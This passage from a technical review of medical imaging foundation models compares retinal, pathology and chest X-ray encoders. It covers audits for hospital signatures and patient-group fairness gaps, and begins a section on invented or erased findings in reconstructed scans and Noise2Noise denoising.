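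Smaller networks also did well in a comparison by Isztl and colleagues, which tested RETFound (303 million parameters) against networks of 23 to 87 million parameters trained on everyday images. On three of four tasks, a compact network of under 30 million parameters was the most accurate. The scores were 97.96% against 97.29% for the best RETFound version at recognising eight categories of OCT scan, 99.24% against 99.06% at grading diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), and 93.19% against 92.57% at detecting glaucoma. RETFound led on grading retinopathy, with 71.15% against 69.61%. The leading version was again the one trained with DINOv2, and the masked autoencoder version was not among the top five.

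The margins are too small to rank the networks. The gap on macular oedema is about one image in 550. Isztl and colleagues trained each network once, for 100 passes through the data, and reported accuracy from the best pass, measured on the same validation images they used to choose it. On glaucoma, the compact network had higher accuracy but RETFound had higher AUROC. A clinic could reasonably try a network a tenth of RETFound's size first.

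Whether a network was pre-trained at all made a much larger difference. On retinopathy, the compact network SwinV2-tiny reached 69.61% with pre-training on everyday images and 55.58% from scratch, even though the collection has 143,669 labelled photographs. Averaged over all the networks, the advantage of pre-training ranged from 5 percentage points on OCT scans to 18 on retinopathy. The pre-trained and from-scratch averages cover different mixes of designs, but every pre-trained network beat every network trained from scratch on all four tasks.

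### Retinal pre-training for under $100

Engelmann and Bernabeu (2024), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data and 400 times less ...*, pre-trained a network called RETFound-Green on 75,000 public retinal photographs. This took eight hours on a graphics card made for computer games, rather than two weeks on expensive processors. They estimate the cost at under $100, compared with about $10,000 for RETFound.

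Their pretext task is a form of denoising in which the target is a representation instead of an image. They start with two copies of the small DINOv2 network and freeze one. The frozen copy processes the clean photograph. The other receives the same photograph with noise added to the pixels and up to a third of the patches blanked out, and they train it to produce the same representations as the frozen copy. To do this, it must infer the missing content from the rest of the retina, as in a masked autoencoder.

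Engelmann and Bernabeu chose this target because a model trained with squared error on pixels averages out small lesions when their position is uncertain. They conjecture that the average of the possible representations would still contain information about the lesions. This requires the frozen network, trained only on everyday images, to represent small lesions distinctly.

With all encoders frozen, RETFound-Green was tested against the original RETFound and DERETFound, another masked autoencoder, on photographs from Brazil, India and China. RETFound-Green was significantly better than both rivals in 68 of 119 comparisons, DERETFound in 21 and RETFound in 13. These counts exaggerate the difference because the statistical test treats 100 random resamplings of the same test images as separate experiments, so even a tiny difference can count as significant. RETFound also did best at recognising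 the most severe grade of retinopathy in the Brazilian photographs. Still, the result shows that a network that takes much less compute to train can be at least competitive.

### Does fine-tuning explain the masked autoencoder's success?

In the original RETFound study, the masked autoencoder beat DINO and three other view-matching methods on most tasks. In the comparison on ultrasound images and microscope slides, where the encoders stayed frozen, a masked autoencoder did badly against DINOv3. Fine-tuning may well explain the difference, since a fine-tuned masked autoencoder did far better than a frozen one on everyday photographs.

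Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues tested every network both frozen and fine-tuned on the ten retinal tasks, so the effect of fine-tuning can be measured directly. With frozen encoders and a linear probe, the four average AUROCs ranged from 0.761 to 0.787, and the RETFound trained with DINOv2 had the highest. Fine-tuning raised that network's average by 0.043, to 0.830. The masked autoencoder version reached 0.809 after fine-tuning. Its frozen average was at least 0.761, so it gained at most 0.048. Fine-tuning therefore helped the masked autoencoder version by at most 0.005 more than the DINOv2 version, which still had the higher average.

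The choice of comparison methods explains more. The original study used the first version of DINO, from 2021, which still slightly outperformed RETFound at predicting wet macular degeneration from photographs (0.866 against 0.862). Two of the other methods used an older type of network, and the RETFound team warned against concluding that masked autoencoders are superior. When the team later trained RETFound with DINOv2 on the same retinal images and with the same computing resources, the new version performed better. But it started from a network trained on 142 million everyday images instead of 1.4 million, so it is not yet known how much of the improvement comes from the training task. The same uncertainty applies to RETFound-Green, which also started from DINOv2. RETFound-Green used higher-resolution images than the original RETFound too, although a version trained at the same resolution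 still did best in the most comparisons.

Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues also suggest that the DINOv2 version's representations are easier to classify because they are more varied. Between pairs of 250 retinal images, the average cosine similarity was 0.975 for the masked autoencoder and 0.798 for the DINOv2 version, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. But representations can be very similar and still contain the information needed to tell them apart. If healthy eyes had the representation (10, 1) and diseased eyes (10, −1), the cosine similarity would be 0.98, yet the second number would separate them perfectly.

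On brain scans, the masked autoencoder beat a JEPA whether the encoders were frozen or fine-tuned. Together with the retinal results, this suggests that how the methods rank depends more on the images, the starting network and which methods are compared than on whether the encoder stays frozen. An engineer choosing between encoders should compare them in the way the hospital will use them.

### Putting expert labels into pre-training

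Pre-training can also use existing labels. Yu and colleagues pre-trained UrFound on 103,786 retinal photographs and 83,484 OCT scans that experts had already annotated for other projects. They turned each label into a short description, so "drusen", for example, might become "yellow deposits under the retina". During pre-training, they hid 75% of each image and half the words of its description. One decoder restored the image, and a second predicted the missing words from the remaining words and the representation of the visible patches. The encoder could reduce the word-prediction loss by recognising signs of disease, even when those signs did not help to restore pixels.

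Yu and colleagues also trained a version without the text, which shows what the expert knowledge contributed. The table gives the AUROC after fine-tuning. RETFound's scores are for the encoder that matches the image type.

| Collection | UrFound without text | UrFound with text | RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS-2019, retinopathy | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.943 |
| IDRID, retinopathy | 0.795 | 0.852 | 0.833 |
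| MESSIDOR-2, retinopathy | 0.843 | 0.882 | 0.864 |
| PAPILA, glaucoma | 0.697 | 0.783 | 0.744 |
| Glaucoma Fundus | 0.935 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| JSIEC, 39 conditions | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Retina, several diseases | 0.871 | 0.901 | 0.862 |
| OCTID, several diseases (OCT) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

With the text descriptions, UrFound did better than RETFound on all eight collections, though some differences are negligible. It did worse on six of the eight without them. The descriptions raised its average AUROC by about 0.03, which made up for having far fewer images. However, UrFound's pre-training used over 187,000 expert annotations, while RETFound's used none, so the approach makes most sense where suitable labels already exist.

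The form of the labels mattered too. The team trained another network directly on 51,556 photographs with retinopathy grades. It matched UrFound on APTOS-2019, which involves the same grading task, but did worse on the three other collections they tested. Training on descriptions of many diseases seems to have produced an encoder with broader uses than training on a single grading scale.

### Outlines without medical labels

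MASS, a method from Gao, Zhang and colleagues' *Learning Generalizable 3D Medical Image Representations from Mask-Guided Self-Supervision* (2026), achieves much of the same goal without annotated medical scans. It uses outlining itself as the pretext task. SAM2, a general program for outlining objects in photographs and video, first marks hundreds or thousands of regions in each unlabelled scan. SAM2 was not trained on medical images and does not name the regions. It only follows visible boundaries, so its outlines are rough and some are wrong.

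The training program then picks one scan and one of its regions and makes two altered copies, changing the position, size, brightness and noise. The network sees the region's outline in the first copy and has to find the same region in the second. To do this for thousands of regions, it has to compute features that identify a structure despite changes in its appearance. Specialists then outline a few scans for fine-tuning. These are the Dice scores, averaged over three runs, with the number of outlined scans in brackets:

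| Target | No pre-training | Masked autoencoder | MASS | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT | 0.752 (10) | 0.780 (10) | 0.837 (10) | 0.836 (23) |
| Abdominal organs, MRI | 0.759 (10) | 0.774 (10) | 0.847 (10) | 0.855 (38) |
| Head and neck | 0.651 (10) | 0.726 (10) | 0.782 (10) | 0.782 (39) |
| Kidney tumours | 0.459 (60) | 0.478 (60) | 0.753 (60) | 0.817 (159) |

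For normal anatomy, training on ten outlined scans worked about as well as training on the full set of 23 to 39. Outlining 13 to 29 fewer scans is a worthwhile saving because someone has to draw every organ in three dimensions. For kidney tumours, MASS did much better than the masked autoencoder, but with 60 outlined scans it still did worse than the network trained on all 159.

The difference between organs and tumours was even greater without fine-tuning. Given one outlined example of each abdominal organ on CT, MASS scored 0.655, but it scored only 0.047 for kidney tumours, even with 60 examples. It learned to find tumours only after fine-tuning on many that experts had labelled. Tumours vary more between patients than organs do in size, shape and position, so an example from another patient may be a poor guide.

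Gao and colleagues also report that the frozen encoder can match a network trained on thousands of labelled scans at classifying diseases absent from the encoder's pre-training. If other groups confirm this, outlining would be a useful pretext task for diagnosis as well as segmentation. MASS still relies on choices by its designers, such as which brightness ranges of a CT scan to show SAM2, which affects which tissues have visible boundaries.

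### What experts still decide

Someone still has to choose which patients' images to use for pre-training. About 88% of RETFound's pre-training images come from Moorfields patients with diabetes. RETFound-Green, pre-trained on a much smaller and more varied set, still did better overall on Engelmann and Bernabeu's diabetic retinopathy tasks, although they had expected RETFound to have an advantage there. They also tested the networks on images from premature infants, who have a different retinal disease and were absent from all the pre-training sets. RETFound was clearly the weakest at identifying the stage of that disease. The networks differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the choice of patients alone, but a large archive from one clinic evidently does not guarantee the best encoder, even for that clinic's speciality.

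Experts also define the disease. A retinopathy screening service mainly needs to know whom to refer to a specialist, not the exact grade. Engelmann and Bernabeu set the referral threshold at grade 2, and a different threshold would change which patients count as positive for the same photographs. For heart failure and stroke, the RETFound team relied on the codes that hospitals assign to admitted patients, so a person who had a mild stroke and never went to hospital would count as healthy. The paper lists I23 and I24 as the codes for stroke. These are heart conditions in the international classification, so this is probably a misprint for I63 and I64, but using the wrong codes would change which patients count as having had a stroke.

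The healthy comparison group needs the same care, and an expert has to suspect a problem with it before anyone can test for it. In one experiment, the RETFound team compared the same heart attack patients, whose average age was 72.1, with healthy groups of different ages. When the healthy group was 5.3 years younger on average, a simple formula using only age reached an AUROC of 0.63, better than the two networks pre-trained only on everyday photographs. RETFound's score stayed stable as the age gap narrowed, which suggests that it used more than signs of ageing.

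Specialists also have to label the cases for fine-tuning and testing, and their labels limit what a test can show. In IDRID, all three networks that Engelmann and Bernabeu tested recognised grade 1, the mildest retinopathy, very poorly. When they trained classifiers on IDRID and tested them on Brazilian photographs, the AUROC for this grade was close to or below 0.5. They suspect that the training labels were inconsistent, since grade 1 is hard to distinguish from the neighbouring grades. Better pre-training cannot correct such labels. The Retina collection produced some of the largest differences between networks, but the RETFound team could find no details of how it was labelled.

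A clinic then has to choose a decision threshold. RETFound's standard procedure selects the category with the highest probability, which treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. For heart attacks, RETFound identified 70% of the people who went on to have one and correctly cleared 67% of the others. Suppose a clinic screened 10,000 people, of whom 100 would have a heart attack within three years. RETFound would flag 70 of those 100 and 3,267 of the others, so only about 2% of the warnings would be correct. This might be acceptable if a warning leads to a blood pressure check, but not if it leads to an invasive procedure. The choice of threshold therefore depends on the harms and costs of the follow-up, which the AUROC does not measure.

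Choosing a threshold is harder when the predicted probabilities are wrong. Hou and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of patients who fall ill. For stroke, the error was 0.212 for RETFound and 0.024 for the medium-sized DINOv2, although RETFound ranked the patients better. In the original RETFound study, RETFound was better calibrated than the networks it was compared with. A hospital would therefore need to check the probabilities on its own patients and perhaps adjust them before setting a threshold.

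Finally, clinicians have to find out whether using the model improves care. The RETFound team used only retrospective data (images and outcomes hospitals had already recorded), and the later retinal comparisons also reused stored images. None of these studies was prospective, with clinicians using the model on new patients as they arrived, or randomised, with patients assigned by chance to care with or without it. They can show that a network ranks past patients well, but a trial would also have to measure whether doctors act on the network's warnings, how many people undergo unnecessary tests, and whether fewer patients lose their sight or have heart attacks.

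## Audits of trained medical models: hospitals, scanners and patient groups

Most of the fine-tuning studies reported a single score for all test patients. Such a score can hide that a classifier works badly for one group of patients or uses the hospital's equipment as a clue to the diagnosis. Auditors check trained models for these faults. They have found that many encoders record where an image came from, but this does not always lead to wrong diagnoses.

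### How to audit an encoder

An image's nearest neighbours are the images whose representations are most similar to its own. If a tumour image's neighbours are mostly tumours from other hospitals, the representation reflects disease more strongly than hospital of origin. The reverse is true if they are mostly healthy tissue from the same hospital.

A linear probe tests for one kind of information, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex. Its accuracy has to be compared with that of always guessing the most common answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that a diagnostic classifier uses it. Nor does it show that pre-training put the information there, because even an untrained network may pass on differences that scanners leave in the pixels.

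To find out whether patients are affected, the auditor has to measure diagnostic performance separately for each group. Many studies report a fairness gap, the AUROC of the best-served group minus that of the worst-served group. But if a classifier ranks patients equally well within each sex and gives all women lower scores, this gap is zero even though a single threshold will miss more sick women than sick men.

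Subgroup tests also require demographic data on the patients. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) lists age, sex and race as available for two large American collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. It lists only age for a Moorfields collection of 26.5 million eye images.

### What 18 public encoders have in common

A hospital that replaces its image encoder with a newer one may assume that the two represent images similarly. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested this assumption on 755,207 images from 14 datasets. They compared 25 public models, 18 for images and 7 for text, and 101 models that they trained themselves.

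The main measure is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that two encoders have in common. If each encoder lists the ten nearest neighbours of an X-ray among 2,500 images and three appear on both lists, the share is 0.3. For two random lists, the share would average 0.004.

On chest X-rays, pairs of public encoders shared an average of 0.091 of their neighbours. An untrained network with random parameters shared 0.036 with them. Agreement between the public encoders was also 0.091 on mammograms and reached 0.300 on patches of microscope slides. On retinal photographs, it was not clearly higher than agreement with the random network. The closest pairs had a common training recipe or starting point. For example, UNI and Phikon-v2, two pathology encoders trained with the DINOv2 recipe, shared 0.603 of their neighbours on tissue patches.

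The encoders agreed much more on some X-rays than on others. The source dataset alone accounted for 48% of this variation, the direction from which the X-ray was taken for 36%, the patient's sex and age for 15%, and 14 medical findings for 10%. These shares overlap, because hospitals differ in their patients and in how they take X-rays. When the team counted only what each factor added to the other three, the dataset still explained 14% and the findings less than 1%.

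The highest agreement, 0.334, was on a Vietnamese collection of children's X-rays, which supplied only about 38 of the 2,500 images. Two encoders that only grouped the children together and picked neighbours at random within the group would have an average agreement of 10/37, or 0.27. Most of the agreement on these images could therefore come from separating children from adults, which is weak evidence of how well either encoder represents disease.

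Information about the scanner was easy to recover. On American X-rays from 79 sites, a linear probe identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with an accuracy of 0.857, compared with 0.319 for always naming the most common one. It identified the institution, out of 37, with an accuracy of 0.466, compared with 0.203 for the same baseline. Theory suggests that masked prediction rewards such features because they appear in every patch, but other training methods evidently capture them too, since RETFound was the only one of the 18 encoders trained by masked prediction.

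### Training the same model twice

The public encoders differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show why they disagree. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore trained their own networks on the same 121,135 chest X-rays, changing one factor at a time. In one experiment they changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

Two small networks trained on labels for 13 findings, with different random seeds, had only 6.2% of their nearest neighbours in common. The share was 41.1% for masked autoencoders, 57.1% for self-distillation, 60.6% for contrastive learning that matches pairs of image views, and 65.3% for contrastive learning that matches X-rays with their written reports. With a second training recipe, the share was 10.0% for training on labels, 66.8% for matching reports and 80.2% for matching image views.

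The team suggests that a loss based on 13 findings controls only the parts of the representation that separate those findings and leaves the rest to chance. The other losses depend on each image's position relative to many others, or on the content of its hidden patches, so they constrain the representation more. The team tested this idea in an artificial model of the data but not in the trained medical networks.

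For contrastive learning with image views, changing the seed altered the networks' neighbours more than changing the patients did. Two networks trained on different patients with the same seed shared 78.0% of their neighbours, while two trained on the same patients with different seeds shared 59.4%. A developer could therefore change which images count as similar just by retraining with a different seed.

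All these networks started from the same DINOv3 parameters, which may have kept them more alike than networks trained from scratch would be. The trained networks shared only 0.033 to 0.146 of their neighbours with that starting network, so they had not stayed close to it. The team trained only one network per objective from random parameters, too few to measure how much two such networks agree. The effect was also weaker in pathology. With the larger networks, label supervision gave 0.360 and the other objectives gave 0.371 to 0.468. This result did not meet the criterion the team had set in advance.

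### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two encoders that sorted X-rays only by scanner would agree perfectly and be useless for diagnosis. In the controlled experiment, the small networks trained on labels agreed least but had the second-highest accuracy, with an average AUROC of 0.797. Contrastive learning with image views had the second-highest agreement but the lowest average AUROC, 0.734. Among the public encoders, three developed for medical images ranked in the four most accurate and also in the four that agreed least with the rest. Choosing an encoder because it agrees with others would have ruled out some of the most accurate ones.

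The team also gave a radiologist 300 sets of three X-rays and asked, for each set, which of two was clinically more similar to the third. For each of the 18 public encoders, the X-ray with the representation closer to the third's was the one the radiologist chose in 43% to 51% of sets. None did significantly better than chance. A second radiologist judged 100 of the sets and agreed with the first on 73.

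The question was often ambiguous, because the team drew the X-rays at random. Exactly one candidate shared a finding with the reference X-ray in only 77 sets, and the encoders' choices matched the radiologist's in 39% to 56% of those, again not significantly better than chance. Both radiologists also came from one department. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about tools that retrieve similar past cases for a doctor to consult. The cases with the closest representations may not be the ones a radiologist would choose, and switching encoders may change many of them.

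### Replacing the encoder under a classifier

A diagnostic classifier trained on one encoder's representations cannot usually work with another's. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried this with encoders whose representations had the same length, the AUROC was 0.506, which is guessing. The obvious solution is to train the classifier again, but that requires labelled cases. They tested a way to avoid this:

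1. Run the old and new encoders on several thousand unlabelled X-rays.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the old representation from the new one.
3. For each new patient, run the new encoder, apply the formula, and give the result to the old classifier.

Classifiers for 14 findings kept an average of 98.7% of their original AUROC when they were transferred from an old encoder to a new one using 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, across 306 combinations of encoders. They kept 93.7% with 2,048 X-rays and had no average loss with 8,192. With up to 25,000 unlabelled X-rays, the transferred classifiers scored 0.011 higher on average than classifiers trained directly on the new encoder with up to 25,000 labels.

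This is compatible with the low agreement between neighbours, because stretching a representation in one direction can change which patients are nearest to each other, while a linear formula can still undo the stretching. Suppose encoder A describes each patient by a disease score and the brightness of the image, and encoder B uses the same two numbers but multiplies the disease score by 10. In encoder A, patients P, Q and R are at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 0), so P's nearest neighbour is R, at a distance of 1. In encoder B, R is at a distance of 10 from P, so P's nearest neighbour is Q, at a distance of 3. Dividing B's disease score by 10 restores A's representation exactly, so A's classifier then works as before.

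An average AUROC ratio of 0.987 does not guarantee that a transferred classifier can safely replace a newly trained one. If the AUROC falls from 0.750 to 0.740, the ratio is 0.987, but the classifier keeps only 96% of the AUROC above 0.5, the level of random guessing. Transfer also worked less well for some tasks, such as telling whether a finding was on the left or the right, where a mistake can be serious. On German bedside X-rays, the AUROC for this task fell from 0.730 to 0.705, and the transferred classifier matched a newly trained one in only 386 of 918 cases.

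The transferred scores may also be higher or lower overall, which could make the old decision threshold wrong without changing the AUROC. If the old classifier used the scanner as a clue to disease, the linear formula may preserve that fault.

### What the FDA's guidance allows

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic software as a medical device, and some later changes require a new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application. The plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and assess their impact. If the FDA authorises the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without applying again. Some changes still require a new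 application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA first finalised guidance on such plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans*, 2024).

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues believe that a manufacturer could include replacing an encoder in such a plan, using the linear formula. They did not test this with a real device or application. Although the transfer requires no labels, a convincing validation would need them, because the manufacturer would have to compare the new version's output with known diagnoses. It would have to do this at the threshold the clinic uses, and separately for each hospital and patient group.

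Comparing nearest neighbours before the change also requires no labels and might give an early warning. Classifiers transferred better between encoders that agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.625. But the team added this analysis after setting its criteria, and the test it had planned, which used a different transfer method, found no significant relationship. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the replacement will work.

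### Hospital signatures in pathology

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and a model can use these differences as clues to a diagnosis. In The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection often used in pathology research, each sample's source code corresponds to one institution and one type of cancer. A classifier trained on these slides can partly identify the cancer by recognizing the source, a method that will fail at a hospital that treats other cancers.

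*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), an early test of ten encoders, compared how often an image's 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type with how often they shared its medical centre. Virchow2 was the only encoder for which neighbours shared the cancer type more often. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), in its summary of that test, reports that probes could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten encoders.

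Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended the test to 20 encoders. Their benchmark, PathoROB, has about 100,000 tissue patches from 34 centres, covering 28 biological classes. Its robustness index counts only two kinds of neighbour: those with the same class from a different centre (SO), and those with a different class from the same centre (OS). The index is

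SO / (SO + OS).

Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has ten neighbours. Four are tumours from A, three are tumours from B, two are normal patches from A, and one is a normal patch from B. The index is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The other five neighbours do not count because they cannot show whether disease or hospital matters more. An encoder that captured no hospital information and separated the classes perfectly would score 1.

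*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Those trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several members of the team work, reports that the hospital can be identified from the representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one of the team's examples, a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

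Aignostics, which develops pathology models, helped create the benchmark and uses it to promote its own encoder. *Atlas 2* (2026) describes its models as the most robust, a claim that independent groups still need to confirm. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives some reassurance about ranking encoders in general. It applied another measure to 20 encoders and found similar rankings on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90.

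*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on sarcomas, a rare group of tumours, with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several models still performed well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. An encoder can therefore contain a hospital's signature and still support a useful classifier, as long as the signature is not a good predictor of the diagnosis in the labelled slides.

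### Removing the hospital's signature

One remedy is to adjust the colours of all slides to a common standard before the encoder processes them. Another, called batch correction, adjusts the encoder's representations afterwards to remove differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced errors caused by the hospital but did not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that some performance was still lost between centres when both remedies were used.

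*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) changes the encoder itself, with a method called SPECTRA. It uses a collection in which researchers stained sections of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each with seven scanners. For each patch, the encoder has to pick from 900 candidates the one that shows the same location on a slide with a different stain or scanner. All the candidates share the same stain and scanner, so the encoder has to find the match from the tissue. Training changes only small added modules, which have less than 5% as many parameters as the encoder.

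The robustness index rose for all seven encoders that the team tested:

| Encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 |

The scores after training are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team used the same index to choose which version of each encoder to keep. Results also improved on tests that played no part in this choice. With stains and scanners held back from training, the encoders found the matching location on a slide from another scanner at least 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 98% before, although the tissue was the same as in training. Average scores for predicting gene activity and classifying cancers rose for every encoder, but the predicted probabilities became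 less reliable for several.

On the benchmark's own classification test, accuracy changed by no more than 0.005 on average over the three datasets. On the TCGA images, the share of neighbours with the correct class fell slightly for every encoder. SPECTRA seems to work mainly by removing information about the hospital rather than adding information about disease, so it should help most where the hospital and the diagnosis are linked in the training data.

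Other groups propose similar corrections. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) trains small added modules on strongly altered images and reports fewer signs of dataset-specific information. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) covers ten encoders, but the SPECTRA team objects that its training method has not been described, so nobody else can reproduce it.

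### Does pre-training widen gaps between patients?

In an early study, *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) compared six pre-trained models. They fine-tuned each on chest X-rays from CheXpert, in which 78% of patients are White, 15% Asian and 7% Black. The test sets were balanced across demographic groups, and each disease was equally common in every group.

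Pre-training on medical images gave higher accuracy than pre-training on everyday images, but larger gaps between groups. The combined predictions of the medically pre-trained models had an AUROC of 0.816, with a gap of 0.014 between the sexes and 0.031 between racial groups. The combined predictions of the models pre-trained on everyday images had an AUROC of 0.804, with gaps of 0.008 and 0.029. The difference in the racial gap is too small to justify choosing one kind of pre-training over the other. All six models did worse on average for women.

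Pre-training usually narrowed the gaps compared with training from scratch. The exception was the masked autoencoder pre-trained on chest X-rays, which had a larger racial gap than the network trained from scratch. Increasing this autoencoder's pre-training from 200 to 800 passes through the data reduced the racial gap from 0.036 to 0.030. Using two collections instead of only the smaller one reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.016 to 0.013.

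*Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2024) audited RETFound on Brazilian patients. RETFound's pre-training data had no images from South America. The team selected 1,416 photographs, half of them showing diabetic retinopathy, and used 60% for fine-tuning. They compared RETFound with a network of the same design trained from scratch. The age gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among four age groups.

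| Share of training images used | RETFound, AUROC | RETFound, age gap | From scratch, AUROC | From scratch, age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.917 | 0.075 | 0.653 | 0.223 |
| 75% | 0.865 | 0.164 | 0.631 | 0.342 |
| 25% | 0.689 | 0.240 | 0.607 | 0.085 |
| 10% | 0.536 | 0.088 | 0.567 | 0.077 |

With all the training images, RETFound was more accurate and had a much smaller gap between age groups. Its gap between the sexes was also smaller (0.041 compared with 0.118). With a quarter of the images, its age gap more than tripled, so when labels are scarce, the average may not reflect poor results for some age groups.

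The evidence is weak, however. A network with about 300 million parameters is unlikely to learn from about 850 photographs without pre-training, so the comparison favours RETFound. The test set had only about 425 photographs, and more than half of the selected images came from patients aged 51 to 75, so chance could have a large effect on the results for the other age groups. The small gaps in the bottom row do not show fairness, because both networks were close to guessing, and guessing works equally badly for every group.

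A larger study found no clear benefit from pre-training. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2025 conference abstract) used 243,331 chest X-rays and compared false-positive rates for Black and White patients. The difference was 0.071 for an ordinary supervised network, 0.085 for RAD-DINO (a self-supervised chest X-ray encoder) and 0.066 for Google's CXR Foundation model. The supervised network's 95% confidence interval, 0.055 to 0.088, includes both other values.

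The abstract suggests that these were false positives for "no finding", meaning sick patients whom the model classed as healthy. If so, a difference of 0.071 would mean that the model missed 71 more cases per 1,000 sick patients in one group than in the other.

### Separating the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning

A performance gap in the final classifier may come from the encoder, the labelled cases or both. If researchers fine-tune two encoders in exactly the same way, any difference between their gaps comes from pre-training. If they keep the encoder and change the labelled cases, any difference comes from fine-tuning.

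Khan and colleagues used both approaches. They first balanced the fine-tuning set by race, reducing every group to the size of the smallest. All the pre-trained models then had smaller racial gaps than the network trained from scratch, and the masked autoencoder pre-trained on chest X-rays benefited especially. Some of its original disadvantage had therefore come from the imbalance in the fine-tuning data, or from how that imbalance combined with what the encoder had already learned.

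In most cases, the models pre-trained on everyday images still had smaller gaps after balancing. The team attributes the remaining difference to pre-training, but some of it could come from the length of fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned the medical models for fewer passes through the data than the corresponding everyday-image models (100 rather than 200, or 20 rather than 30 for one medical model) because the medical models learned faster. Balancing the number of patients also does not make the labels equally accurate for every group.

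Khosravi and colleagues found smaller gaps between patient groups when they replaced labels from a rule-based program with labels that a large language model had extracted from the radiologists' reports. The racial gap fell from 0.071 to 0.054 for the supervised network, from 0.085 to 0.068 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.066 to 0.054 for Google's model. Gaps between age groups fell by 35% to 46%. The pre-trained encoders were unchanged, so pre-training cannot explain the improvement. But it is unclear from the abstract whether the new labels were also used in the test set. If they were, some of the improvement may come from measuring the same predictions more accurately, not from fairer predictions.

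Hospital signatures can also cause harm when the encoder retains them from pre-training and the labelled cases link them with the disease. A clinic that cannot retrain the encoder can still reduce the risk by collecting both healthy and diseased cases from every hospital and scanner it uses. It also has to test the classifier on cases from a hospital that supplied none of the labelled cases, because a classifier that relies on hospital signatures would still score well at the hospitals that did.

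## Reconstructed and synthetic medical images: findings invented or erased

Hospitals are interested in networks that produce medical scans because they could allow a lower dose of radiation or a shorter examination, but these networks can also add or remove findings. The radiologist who reads such a scan usually has no true version to compare it with, whereas each hospital can check a classifier against expert labels.

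Researchers disagree about what to call these errors. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" for both invented and erased findings. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for invented findings and calls a missing lesion an "illusion". A low hallucination count may therefore leave out every lesion the network erased.

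### Denoising without a clean reference

Noise2Noise trains a denoiser without clean images, using a second noisy copy of each image as the target. The network receives one copy, and training minimizes the squared error between its output and the other copy. The network cannot learn to reproduce the noise in the second copy, because nothing in the first copy predicts it.

Suppose a pixel's true value is 100, and the second copy shows 90 or 110 with equal probability. If the network outputs a, its average loss is

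½(a − 90)² + ½(a − 110)² = (a − 100)² + 100.

With a clean target, the loss would be (a − 100)². The noisy target adds 100 to the loss regardless of the network's output, so the best output is the same. In general, let x be the clean value, f the network's output and e the noise in the second copy. The loss is (f − x − e)², which expands to (f − x)² − 2(f − x)e + e². The middle term averages to zero because e averages to zero for any given first copy, and the last term does not depend on the network.

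The proof in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* rests on three assumptions. First, the noise in the two copies must be independent given the true image. If a scanner fault brightens the same spot in both copies, the network learns to keep the bright spot. Second, the noise in the target copy must average zero, although the noise in the input copy can take any form. Third, the loss must be squared error or one of a related family. Absolute error fails because it is minimised by the median rather than the mean. If a pixel's true value is 100 and the noise is −5 in nine cases out of ten and +45 in the tenth, the noise averages zero, but the best prediction under absolute error is 95.

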